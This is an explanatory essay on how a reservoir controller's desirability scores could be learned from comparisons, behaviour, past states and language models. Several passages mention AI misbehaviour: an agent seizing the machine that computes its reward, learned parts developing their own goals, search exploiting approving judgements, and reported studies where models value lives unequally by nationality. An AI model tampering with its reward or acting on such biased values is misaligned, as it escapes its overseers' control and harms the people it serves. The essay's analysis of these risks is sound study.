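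Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the best of three outcomes is best because of fish counts in a table that few people read, while anyone can see that the middle outcome is better than the worst. The best outcome beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 88% of the time. The majority picks the better outcome in every pair, but the fitted scores put the middle outcome first because it beats the worst by such a wide margin. More votes of the same kind don't help. Xing proved that comparisons alone cannot separate what people value from what they notice and what they pick by default. When attention is low, halving it also quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which of two outcomes is better. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers, Xing found loops that sampling noise could not explain.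 These loops show that real votes can violate the model's assumption, although inattention is only one possible cause.

The engineers also have to make an assumption about what people are judging. Suppose residents compare two films. In the first, an operator does everything right in a storm, but the town floods anyway. In the second, an operator sleeps through a calm morning. Someone judging results prefers the second film, while someone judging conduct prefers the first. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) reports that the reward is easier to identify if people judge by regret, meaning how far each action fell short of the best available one. But this assumption helps only if the raters do judge that way. Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences* that people's preferences can also shift while they label a long series of examples,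 although training treats their answers as independent.

The number of comparisons needed depends on what the engineers already know. If the true score is a weighted sum of p known features, such as water level and number of flooded houses, slightly more than p well-chosen comparisons can in principle determine the score for every state. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point but warns that in practice nobody knows whether the score has that form. Without that assumption, the paper's guarantee covers only the examples that people compared.

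### Behaviour

Residents may misjudge a written description of a flood, but the operators have made real decisions about floods for years. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from such a record and looks for a reward that explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. Most current versions assume that people are noisily rational, choosing better actions more often but not always:

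$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)},$$

where Q is the total future reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s. The algorithm proposes a reward, works out how someone pursuing it would act, compares that with the record, and adjusts the reward until the two agree as closely as possible.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists separately developed almost the same mathematics as inverse reinforcement learning. Economists wanted to predict what people would do under conditions that had never occurred. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so its history gives little direct evidence about a lower tax, but a model of what drivers want can predict how they would respond to one. A reservoir AI needs the same ability to handle storms that no operator has faced. According to Rawat and Rust, the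 largest published application is in Google Maps, where researchers used a model with 360 million parameters to learn route preferences from 110 million trips, improving the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

Route choice is a favourable case, because drivers make the same kind of decision over and over and know the result by evening. Even with perfectly rational people, though, behaviour leaves part of the reward open. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result. Choose any function Φ of the state, let γ be the discount on future rewards, and define

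$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The new reward adds a bonus when a person enters a state and subtracts it when they leave, so someone maximizing total reward over an unlimited future behaves the same under the new reward as under the original. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) explains that demonstrations therefore show which actions a person prefers in a given state, but not how good that state is compared with others.

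This is a problem for a desirability model, which is meant to compare states. Suppose the learned reward includes a spurious bonus of 50 whenever the reservoir becomes full, and subtracts it again when the level drops. An agent that plans indefinitely gains nothing from the bonus. A planner that scores only tomorrow's state includes the 50 but not the later deduction, so it keeps the reservoir too full. Watching people act under other conditions would not expose the bonus, because it cancels out there too. The engineers have to rule it out with a further assumption about the reward.

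### Wants and mistakes

A worse ambiguity appears once people can make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward and a way of deciding, which includes the person's biases and turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward could have produced them under some way of deciding.

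An operator might hold the water on clear mornings and release it before storms. The scores below come from the storm example, and the last column reverses their signs.

| Morning | Plan | Expected score if the operator wants a dry town | Expected score if the operator wants the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Hold (chosen) | 100 | −100 |
| Clear | Release | 80 | −80 |
| Storm forecast | Hold | −230 | 230 |
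| Storm forecast | Release (chosen) | 80 | −80 |

The operator may want a dry town and pick the plan with the higher score, or may want the opposite and always pick the plan that serves that goal worst. Both explanations fit every morning on record and will fit every future morning.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simpler explanation does not help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The perverse explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so the two have almost the same length. Other useless explanations are among the shortest of all, such as that the operator wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, or that the operator wants to do exactly what the operator does. These are short because every explanation has to reproduce the operator's behaviour, and they contain hardly anything else.

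A true account would also have to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture from such cases that the true account is longer than the useless ones. They assume a reasonable programming language for their results about length. More observation would not help, because they already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

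The same problem arises with more plausible explanations. Suppose an operator keeps holding water when the chance of a flood is 10%. If a flood scores −1000, holding averages −10, compared with 80 for releasing, so holding looks like an error. The operator may score a flood at −1000 but think the chance is only 1%, which would make holding worth 89. Or the operator may know the chance is 10% but score a flood at only −50, which would make holding worth 85. An AI that accepts the second explanation will hold the water when the chance is 10%, even though it expects to flood the town one time in ten.

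People separate each other's wants from their mistakes every day. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which they did not get from observation alone. An AI would need such assumptions too. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah considers treating everything people do as possibly mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thinks this is better than most such assumptions but points out that people can also be wrong about how they want their lives to go. At the dam, the engineers have a simpler way to partly address the problem, which is to ask the operator how likely a flood is. An answer of 1% would point to a mistaken forecast.

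### Weighing simplicity against competence

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal from a training programme for alignment researchers, adds an assumption of this kind to the search for simple goals, namely that people are fairly good at getting what they want. First, engineers train a world model purely to predict observations. One program then helps to recognise the operator in the world model, and another, the Agentometer, searches for the policy the operator is following. A third program, the Utiliscope, works out which utility functions the operator could be pursuing with that policy, and a planner searches for actions that score well on them. The utility functions apply to sequences of the world model's internal states, so they can score histories.

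The Utiliscope's rule, in its simplest form, gives each candidate utility function U the weight

$$w(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr(\text{a random policy does at least as well as the operator, judged by } U)}.$$

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U, so the numerator gives more weight to simple goals. The denominator gives more weight to goals the operator would be unusually good at achieving.

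Some invented numbers show how the rule breaks the tie between opposite goals. Suppose "keep the town dry and supplied" takes 30 bits to describe, and only one random gate policy in 2⁴⁰ does as well at it as the operator. That goal's weight is then 2⁻³⁰ × 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁰. The opposite goal takes about 31 bits, and nearly every random policy achieves it better than the operator does, so its weight is about 2⁻³¹. "Wants nothing" takes only one bit, but every policy does equally well at it, so its weight is 2⁻¹.

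The goal "do exactly what the operator did" is harder to exclude. Over a year of daily yes-or-no decisions, it takes about 365 bits to write down, and a policy that tosses a coin each day matches it once in 2³⁶⁵ tries. Its weight is therefore about 1, well below the real goal's 2¹⁰. But if the exponent on competence rises from 1 to 1.1, the copying goal's weight rises to about 2³⁶, while the real goal's rises only to 2¹⁴. The system would then treat every mistake the operator made as something the operator wanted. The proposal suggests two partial remedies. The first is to test on simpler agents to find the right balance, which is expected to differ from the simple formula. The second is to give less weight to goals at which the operator would be implausibly perfect.

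They tested the rule only on a tiny example and acknowledged several problems. They did not know, even in principle, how to find all the computations running inside a neural network's world model. The search might pick out a chess program, a thermometer or evolution instead of a person, because any of these could look more competent and have a simpler goal. People may not act as if they were maximising any utility function they would endorse. The learned parts of the system might also develop their own goals. One of the three came to see this last danger as the plan's main problem, another came to doubt that such an architecture would lead to general AI, and the third became more worried about choosing the right measure of simplicity. They thought combining several people's utility functions would be comparatively easy, which seems optimistic given what the voting results imply about pooling.

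The rule makes a hidden assumption explicit, so engineers can argue about it and vary it. But they have no practical way to compute what the rule defines until someone can find the operator inside a large world model.

### Judgements of imagined situations

A record of ordinary days contains little information about rare events such as floods, and causing a flood to collect data would be dangerous. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) instead asks people about invented situations. Its method, ReQueST, first uses random exploration to train a model of how the environment behaves. It then generates short sequences of events, asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trains several networks to predict the labels. After enough rounds, a planner uses the networks' averaged predictions to choose actions.

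ReQueST generates four kinds of sequence: those where the networks' predictions differ most, those they predict will be best, those they predict will be worst, and those least like anything the user has already labelled. The predicted best sequences are especially useful for this design because a planner will search for whatever scores highest, so it makes sense for a person to look at those first. At the dam, the engineers would have the system generate the hypothetical week it scores highest and show it to the residents before moving any gate.

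The researchers tested the method with simulated users on handwritten digits, a small navigation task and a car-racing game. In the navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map, near its goal, with a trap in the opposite corner. In the test it started beside the trap. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Comparison methods that were limited to queries about states the agent had visited recognised no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's model had at first predicted high reward in an unlabelled region beyond the goal, but the simulated user corrected this error in response to an early query.

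The researchers designed the task so that the comparison methods would rarely see the trap. When training and test started in the same place, ReQueST did no better than those methods, and sometimes did worse. A simpler method that used questions about random points anywhere on the map also learned the task, but more slowly. Much of the benefit therefore came from being able to ask about places the agent had not visited.

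That freedom depends on a good model of the environment and on users who understand what they see. In the racing game, sequences that broke the game's physics were hard to interpret, and realistic ones worked better. Reddy and colleagues also warned that people may be unable to judge long-running systems such as public transport. A reservoir probably poses a similar problem. Residents can label a flooded street at once, but they would find it much harder to judge a fishery's slow decline over thirty years from a simulation.

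### What people have left behind

All these methods need someone to answer questions or keep records. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) instead inferred preferences from the current state of the world. People have been acting in the world for a long time, so its state already reflects some of what they want. If a robot enters a room where an intact vase stands in the middle of the floor, people have presumably been walking around it to avoid breaking it.

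Their algorithm considers every past that could have led to the present state s₀, and looks for the reward weights θ that make this state most likely:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

They tested it in small grid worlds, where the designers supplied the rules of the environment and the features that might matter. The robot avoided the vase even when told only to reach a door. It inferred from two apples in a basket that it should pick more. It also used up a battery to keep a toy train running, since one battery was already missing and the train was still going. When the instructions did not mention the train, a robot trained with either of two methods that only penalised it for changing things left the battery alone.

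The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any path the person would have taken. The person had never had a chance to break the vase, so finding it intact was no evidence that they cared about it, and the robot walked into it. When the algorithm did not know where the person had started, it considered more possible pasts and avoided the vase. Its conclusions also depend on how long it assumes people have been at work. Two picked apples suggest that someone wants apples if the picking took a few minutes, but that nobody cares much if it took a whole day.

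Shah and colleagues note that people also want things they did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the air. The trout in the river are another example if they were there before the town. An algorithm could make the opposite error with the crack in the dam, which is unrepaired because nobody knows about it. If the algorithm assumes people knew, it would conclude that they don't mind. This evidence therefore works best for things that people could easily have spoiled but took care not to.

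*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written parts with learned networks that simulate human actions backwards in time. The system reproduced a skill in a simulated robot from a single state. Using learned networks removes one practical obstacle, but the example state came from a policy that was already optimal for the skill, and few towns are the result of optimal decisions.

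### Checking the fitted model

Whatever evidence the scores come from, engineers usually test them by held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training that the model predicts correctly. If ten comparisons in a thousand involve a flood and the model gets all ten wrong, it can still be 99% accurate. Even a model with 100% accuracy can lead to the wrong decision. If it gives C a score of 60 instead of −1000, it still predicts every majority choice, but its scores favour holding the water on the storm morning.

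Another test is to build an agent that pursues the scores and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why this can mislead. Suppose people rank three outcomes A, B, C, where A is a full, safe reservoir and C is a flood, but the model has learned the order A, C, B. The agent behaves perfectly as long as A is available. In a drought, A is impossible, and the agent chooses the flood over B. An agent can also behave badly when the scores are right, because it learned badly.

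They propose comparing the two reward functions directly, with a measure called EPIC. It first removes the bonuses that cancel out over time, by adjusting each reward for the average reward of leaving the states at either end of the step:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\,[\,\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\,],$$

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps:

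$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that always lead to the same best behaviour and 1 for exact opposites. If a reward depends only on the state, and the engineers want to count the cancelling bonuses, they can leave out the first step. This suits the reservoir's planner, since those bonuses would change its decisions. The distance between scores of 100, 80 and 60 and scores of 100, 80 and −1000 is then 0.25, with all three states weighted equally. Scores of 10, 8 and −100 are at distance 0 from the second set, because only the unit has changed. But if the engineers leave floods out of the test, the distance between the first two sets also drops to 0.

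The result of such a test therefore depends on which situations it includes. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward everywhere except near a spot behind a wall, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on data from random movement and almost zero on data from an expert, but about 0.4 on a mixture of the two, which explored more widely. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

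They also proved that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. The limit grows with a factor K, which measures how much more often the optimised agents visit a situation than the test did. A planner that searches hard for strange high-scoring states makes K large, so the guarantee is weakest where the design most depends on it. Testing too broadly is also a problem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on impossible steps, where their values mean little.

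In the same maze experiments, an agent trained on rewards learned from comparisons scored −5.6, close to the best possible. Agents trained on rewards learned from demonstrations, using a form of inverse reinforcement learning, scored −27 and −31, although the imitating policies trained alongside those rewards did well. These rewards seem to have been sensible along the demonstrator's path and wrong elsewhere. This favours comparisons for a planner that will leave the demonstrated path. However, the comparisons were made by a program with access to the true reward, so they had none of the errors people make when tired or inattentive.

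Outside such experiments, nobody has the true reward to compare with. Engineers can still measure the distance between models trained on different evidence. A large distance shows that at least one model is wrong, but a small distance is only weak evidence that they are right, because both may make the same mistakes.

In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the simpler, correlation-only form of EPIC to test whether models can score states in unfamiliar settings. Their benchmark contains 2,454 sequences from five text environments, including household chores, science experiments and online shopping. The reward measures progress towards a goal stated in words, such as putting a hot mug in a cabinet, so the models did not have to work out what people want. Even so, models trained in one environment had 138% more error on average in the others.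 Across all five, they did about as badly as a naive baseline, which had an error of 0.54. A model trained on all five environments had an error of 0.28.

The paper's own method, StateFactory, had an error of 0.30 without any training on the benchmark, slightly better than the 0.32 of a language model asked to judge progress directly. StateFactory uses a language model to rewrite each observation and the goal as lists of objects and their properties, then measures how closely the two lists match. Most of the improvement came from the rewriting. The error was 0.57 with raw observations, 0.43 with a plain summary of the state, 0.35 with a list of objects, and 0.30 with objects and their separate properties. When an agent used these scores to rank its possible actions, its success rate on household tasks rose from 34% to 56%. A desirability model trained on ordinary weeks at the dam may therefore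 fail in a flood for the same reason that the shopping model failed at chores. A better description of the river could help as much as more comparisons.

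## Using what language models already know about human values

Developers train large language models on far more writing about floods, fish and broken promises than any town could produce for its own desirability model. The reservoir's engineers might therefore skip most of the work of collecting comparisons by describing each predicted outcome to a language model and asking it for a score.

### Barnett's argument

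In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this possibility should change some minds about how hard alignment is. He was writing about Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and used OpenAI's GPT-4 as evidence. His argument has four steps.

1. The value identification problem asks for an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can.
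2. MIRI's researchers expected this problem to be hard, quite apart from the problem of getting an AI to care about what the function returns.
3. People can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad, and its answers are nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's.
4. So value identification is easier than MIRI's researchers made it out to be.

The "explicit" function Barnett has in mind gives its ratings openly, so engineers could connect it to a planner. It is more or less the reservoir's desirability model. Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand human values. But an AI that merely understands them might lie about them or stay silent, and then nobody could use it to look up the value of an outcome.

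For the second step, Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Soares about the broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it only to fill a cauldron. Soares called the story fairly realistic as fictional AI goes. He also treated learning the objective and connecting it to the search for actions as separate tasks. Barnett guesses that MIRI's researchers expected machines to understand ordinary language only just before they reached general intelligence, too late to help with specifying goals. Bensinger has said he and Yudkowsky did not expect language ability like GPT-4's so early.

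The first step is more open to dispute, because it uses an ordinary person's judgement as the standard. Barnett takes this standard partly from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky. In the essay, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a wish-granting device can satisfy the wish by throwing her out of it. The essay places the missing judgements in the wisher's own brain, which suggests that an ordinary person's judgements would be enough. But Barnett also quotes a statement of the problem that sets a higher standard, a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. GPT-4 was given only a few paragraphs of text. Later models can handle other kinds of input, as Barnett expected, but a photograph of a full reservoir doesn't capture the complete physical state of the dam.

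### The replies

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying that the essay's point was the complexity of what an AI would have to want, and that he had never claimed a superintelligence would be unable to predict human values. People who share his view also argue that an AI's goals are harder to get right than its beliefs, because false beliefs lead to bad predictions that expose the error and allow it to be corrected, but nothing similar corrects an AI that predicts well and wants the wrong things. Their critics answer that training can penalise bad choices just as it penalises bad predictions.

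Barnett accepts that a model can know what people value without caring about it, and says that GPT-4 may not care about human values at all. The reply therefore does not refute his narrower claim. It also has less force against a separate desirability model than against an agent, because the desirability model's scores are predictions of what people would want, and the engineers can check those predictions against what residents say.

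The remaining difficulty is getting an agent to pursue the scores. Barnett thinks an explicit function makes this easier, because the agent would only have to care about the function's output. Yudkowsky objects that any function has to run on a physical machine, and a capable agent may find it easier to take over that machine than to improve the river. Barnett is more optimistic about supervisors staying in control, since judging a plan is usually easier than producing one and engineers can use tools without goals to help them judge.

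Another reply is that a nearly accurate account of human values may not be enough. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with almost every human value but no preference for novelty could still bring about a bad outcome. By its values, for instance, a future that repeated one pleasant day for ever would be no worse than a varied one. Barnett's critics also point out that people's answers to moral questions are only a proxy for what is good, and a strong enough search will find outcomes that get approving answers for the wrong reasons.

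This objection is more serious, and matching an ordinary person's judgement does not answer it. A resident who graded a million strange release schedules would probably approve a few disastrous ones, so a language model could be exactly as reliable as that resident and still be unsafe to maximise. Barnett's argument does show that value learning need not start from nothing, and that a modern system is unlikely to flood a room because someone asked it to fill a cauldron.

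### Predictions, choices and motives

If the engineers ask a language model, "Would most residents of this town rather have a full reservoir or living trout?", its answer is a prediction about people. If they ask, "Which would you prefer?", they get a choice that the model presents as its own. To test whether the outcome motivates the model, they could offer living trout as the prize for a well-written flood report and see whether the report improves. These three methods can give different results. A model might predict the town's wants perfectly, choose differently when asked about itself, and write the same report whatever the prize.

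For the reservoir, we need the prediction. Much of the recent research has measured the choices instead, and its results are weaker evidence about human values than they may seem.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that strong models agreed with people fairly often on the basic version of each moral scenario, but were overconfident. On a measure of how many judgements fall near an even split, people scored 0.6, while models in the Claude 4.5 and GPT series scored 0.2 or less. These models were confident even where they disagreed with most people. Several small models looked as undecided as people, but apparently because their answers were partly random. When the researchers varied the circumstances of a scenario, some models' judgements shifted as people's did for one kind of change, but very differently for another.

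Overconfidence would distort the reservoir's scores even if the model always predicted the majority view correctly. A town split 55 to 45 over the trout would look almost unanimous, and the planner would sacrifice too much water or too many fish.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the choices that models present as their own. Their prompt describes two outcomes, asks which state of the world the model would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. They used 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and tested 23 models. Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, they asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. The pooled answers gave the probability that a model picks one outcome over the other in each pair they tested.

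They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The outcome with the higher draw wins, so

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}.$$

Φ(d) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below d. Suppose the full reservoir has a mean one point above the half-full one, and each has a variance of 0.5. The square root of the summed variances is then 1, and the model picks the full reservoir Φ(1) = 84% of the time. With the same means but a variance of 3.5 for the half-full reservoir, the square root would be 2 and the figure would fall to Φ(0.5) = 69%. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate variance for each outcome. To fit the model, a program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones,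 and the researchers test the result on pairs they held back.

The fit improved as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. The utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, which matters for a planner that has to weigh a 30% chance of a flood. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

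Some of the fitted values were ones that hardly anybody would endorse. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve for each country X,

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

where N is the number of lives saved, and then looked for numbers with equal utility. If a were 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b were 2.3 higher for Japan, then one Japanese life would equal ten American ones, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3. That is roughly the rate they found for GPT-4o. Asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

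A reservoir controller built on such choices might protect one street better than another because of where its residents were born. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o would have predicted that the town wanted this. The engineers' mistake would have been asking GPT-4o to choose instead of asking it to predict what the town wants.

Because of the logarithm, a modest change in how often the model picks each option can also produce a large change in what a life appears to be worth. If the difference in b shrank from 2.3 to 1.4, the rate would drop from ten American lives to about four.

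### The same model in different tasks

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held under translation, rewording and unrelated text in the prompt. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues instead varied the task the model was doing when it made its choice. The model might be writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, while a neutral version asked only the question. Each model could reason for up to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) before choosing. The study covered five models and more than 1.2 million choices.

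In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had models compare 15 countries on six traits in different tasks. Four traits were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were objective, such as life expectancy. For each model and trait, they compared the results of every pair of tasks and found a significant difference in 37% of these comparisons. They reran the experiment on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, to measure the effects of rewording and sampling randomness alone. Rewording made a significant difference in 10% of tests and randomness in 5%.

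They also fitted Thurstonian utilities to 50 outcomes. The overall order was similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The changes were larger for human lives and animals than for world events such as nuclear war. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices for a school essay, preventing an AI from modifying itself ranked above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It ranked higher for two regions when the task was a video blog, and for none in the other three tasks.

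The sizes of the differences were less stable than the order. Trhlik and colleagues divided each outcome's utility by another's and compared this ratio across the five tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Such ratios depend on the scale's zero point, which the researchers set at "no change", and can become very large when an outcome's utility is close to zero. The median is therefore more informative than the extreme cases, where ratios changed more than thirtyfold. Even so, the exchange rate between money and human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89.

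The data don't support treating the neutral version as the model's real view and the others as distortions. The neutral version's utilities differed from the rest more than those of any other version except Reddit, and in the country comparisons all five models favoured richer countries more under the neutral version than they did on average. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether a new task changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. A change in the guess alone would be almost as bad for a desirability model, since a flood's score should not depend on whether the prompt resembles a school essay.

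Two other studies give reason to doubt that a model has a single ranking even when the task stays the same. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had seven open-weight models compare city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes, and groups of people in the path of a runaway car. No single utility, however noisy, could account for the cycles in their choices, and a mixture of several rankings predicted new choices better. This is hard to reconcile with *Utility Engineering*, which found almost no cycles, though the two studies used different models and outcomes. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), four models appeared to share one moral ranking when the researchers pooled all the answers, and its top and bottom matched those of most human participants. The shared ranking disappeared within individual sets of questions. For GPT-5.2,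 DeepSeek and Grok, answers in fewer than half of the sets fitted a consistent ranking of the kind found in the pooled answers.

Pooling can thus produce an orderly, human-looking ranking that the model does not apply in any particular case. A planner compares particular cases, so the pooled ranking may be a poor guide to the scores the planner would receive.

### Whether the preferences motivate anything

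Mazeika and colleagues suggested that models may use their utilities to guide decisions, but their museum question still requires a choice. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer.

They first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models in four domains. Three domains concerned saving lives across different religions, nationalities and animal species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The fits predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and none was below 88.9%. Then they had the same models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the outcome offered,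 which was from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three language models compared the two resulting pieces in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes.

Across 8,400 such pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. Widening the utility gap made no difference, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. Even pieces written with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did no better than pieces written from a prompt that offered nothing.

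Other comparisons did find differences, so this null result can't be explained by the models already doing their best or by the judges being unable to tell good work from bad. Work from prompts that ended by urging the model to do well beat work from the same prompts without the urging 76.8% of the time. Work from prompts that called the model "world-class" beat work from prompts that called it "skilled" 61.2% of the time. The text about the sponsor also mattered when the outcome was plainly harmful, since work for those sponsors won only 40.5% of the time against work with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

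*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in economic games. The researchers estimated models' preferences from their direct answers, then used those preferences to predict the models' choices in the final round, when there were no later moves to consider. The models' choices differed from the predictions, most consistently in how much money they took for themselves.

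These results make it less likely that a strange exchange rate is a hidden goal the model will pursue. Zhou and Ackerman note that they did not test the newest frontier models, and that such preferences might matter in other settings. The reservoir engineers want a component that ranks floods below full reservoirs. It does not have to try harder when a flood is coming, so a lack of motivation is not a defect.

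Bias is still a concern. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences had mixed or no effects on task performance but predicted which donations the models recommended and which requests they refused. Scoring an outcome is much more like recommending a donation than like writing a good essay, so a preference that doesn't affect a model's task performance could still bias its scores.

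### What a reward model inherits

The engineers could try to remove such leanings by training the language model further on the residents' own comparisons. Developers usually make reward models this way, starting from an existing language model and adjusting it until it predicts people's preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how much the original model still influences the reward model after this training.

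Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, score every token in their vocabularies as a possible answer to 54 questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had found that a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest while a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues found this pattern across the ten models, with those built on Llama giving relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

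They traced it back to the language models themselves. If reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from model π₁ produced model π₂, the reward behind the change would have to be

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where β is the strength of the penalty and c depends only on the prompt. The formula works for any two models, even if nobody turned one into the other. If Llama answers "Freedom" ten times as often as Gemma does, the implied reward for that answer is β ln 10, plus the constant. Christian and colleagues weighted these scores so that words neither model would ever use did not count. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma and a Llama model, "Freedom" came out above "Love", and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

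To see whether more human data removes the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through. With about 100,000 comparisons, it mostly disappeared. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after the same number of comparisons. Another developer's pair still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, perhaps because its training method was designed to preserve the original model's abilities.

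The experiments show that the choice of base model can influence the scores, but they used small models and mostly one-word answers, so they don't show how large the effect would be on a page describing a flood. Few towns will ever collect 100,000 comparisons. Suppose the controller has to score an early evacuation that keeps everyone safe but forces people out of their homes, and the residents' comparisons never covered such a case. A Llama-based model might put more weight on the lost freedom, and a Gemma-based one on looking after the neighbours.

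### Reading the town's standard off a model

The engineers can avoid some of these problems by asking the model what the residents want instead of what it prefers. A good question would specify who is affected, what they know, and whether the score should reflect what they want now or what they would want if better informed. The answer is then a prediction that can be proved wrong. The engineers could compare a few hundred such predictions with residents' real answers, including some about floods and other rare events, before relying on the model's other predictions.

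The engineers should also ask the model about the same outcome in several different settings. Its coarse judgements, such as that a flooded street is worse than a low reservoir, are likely to stay the same, because the overall order changed little in the study by Trhlik and colleagues. Its estimate of how many trout equal one flooded cellar will probably change, and the storm decision depended on this kind of number. The model can therefore provide a broad ranking of many outcomes, but the engineers would do better to measure the largest gaps between outcomes by asking residents to choose between gambles.

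Comparing models from different families helps expose what each inherited from its training. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models grow more alike, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If that data contains little about people who live below dams, every model may misjudge what those people want in the same way. Disagreement is more useful because it helps the engineers choose which outcomes to show the residents next.

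## Scoring the actual state rather than how it looks

Learning desirability from people's judgements works only if they know what state they are judging. Suppose a resident rates last night using a single camera on the upper street. The picture shows a dry road with the full reservoir behind it, so the resident gives the night 100. But the lower town, out of the camera's view, was under two metres of water. The actual state was C, which the same resident would have scored at −1000.

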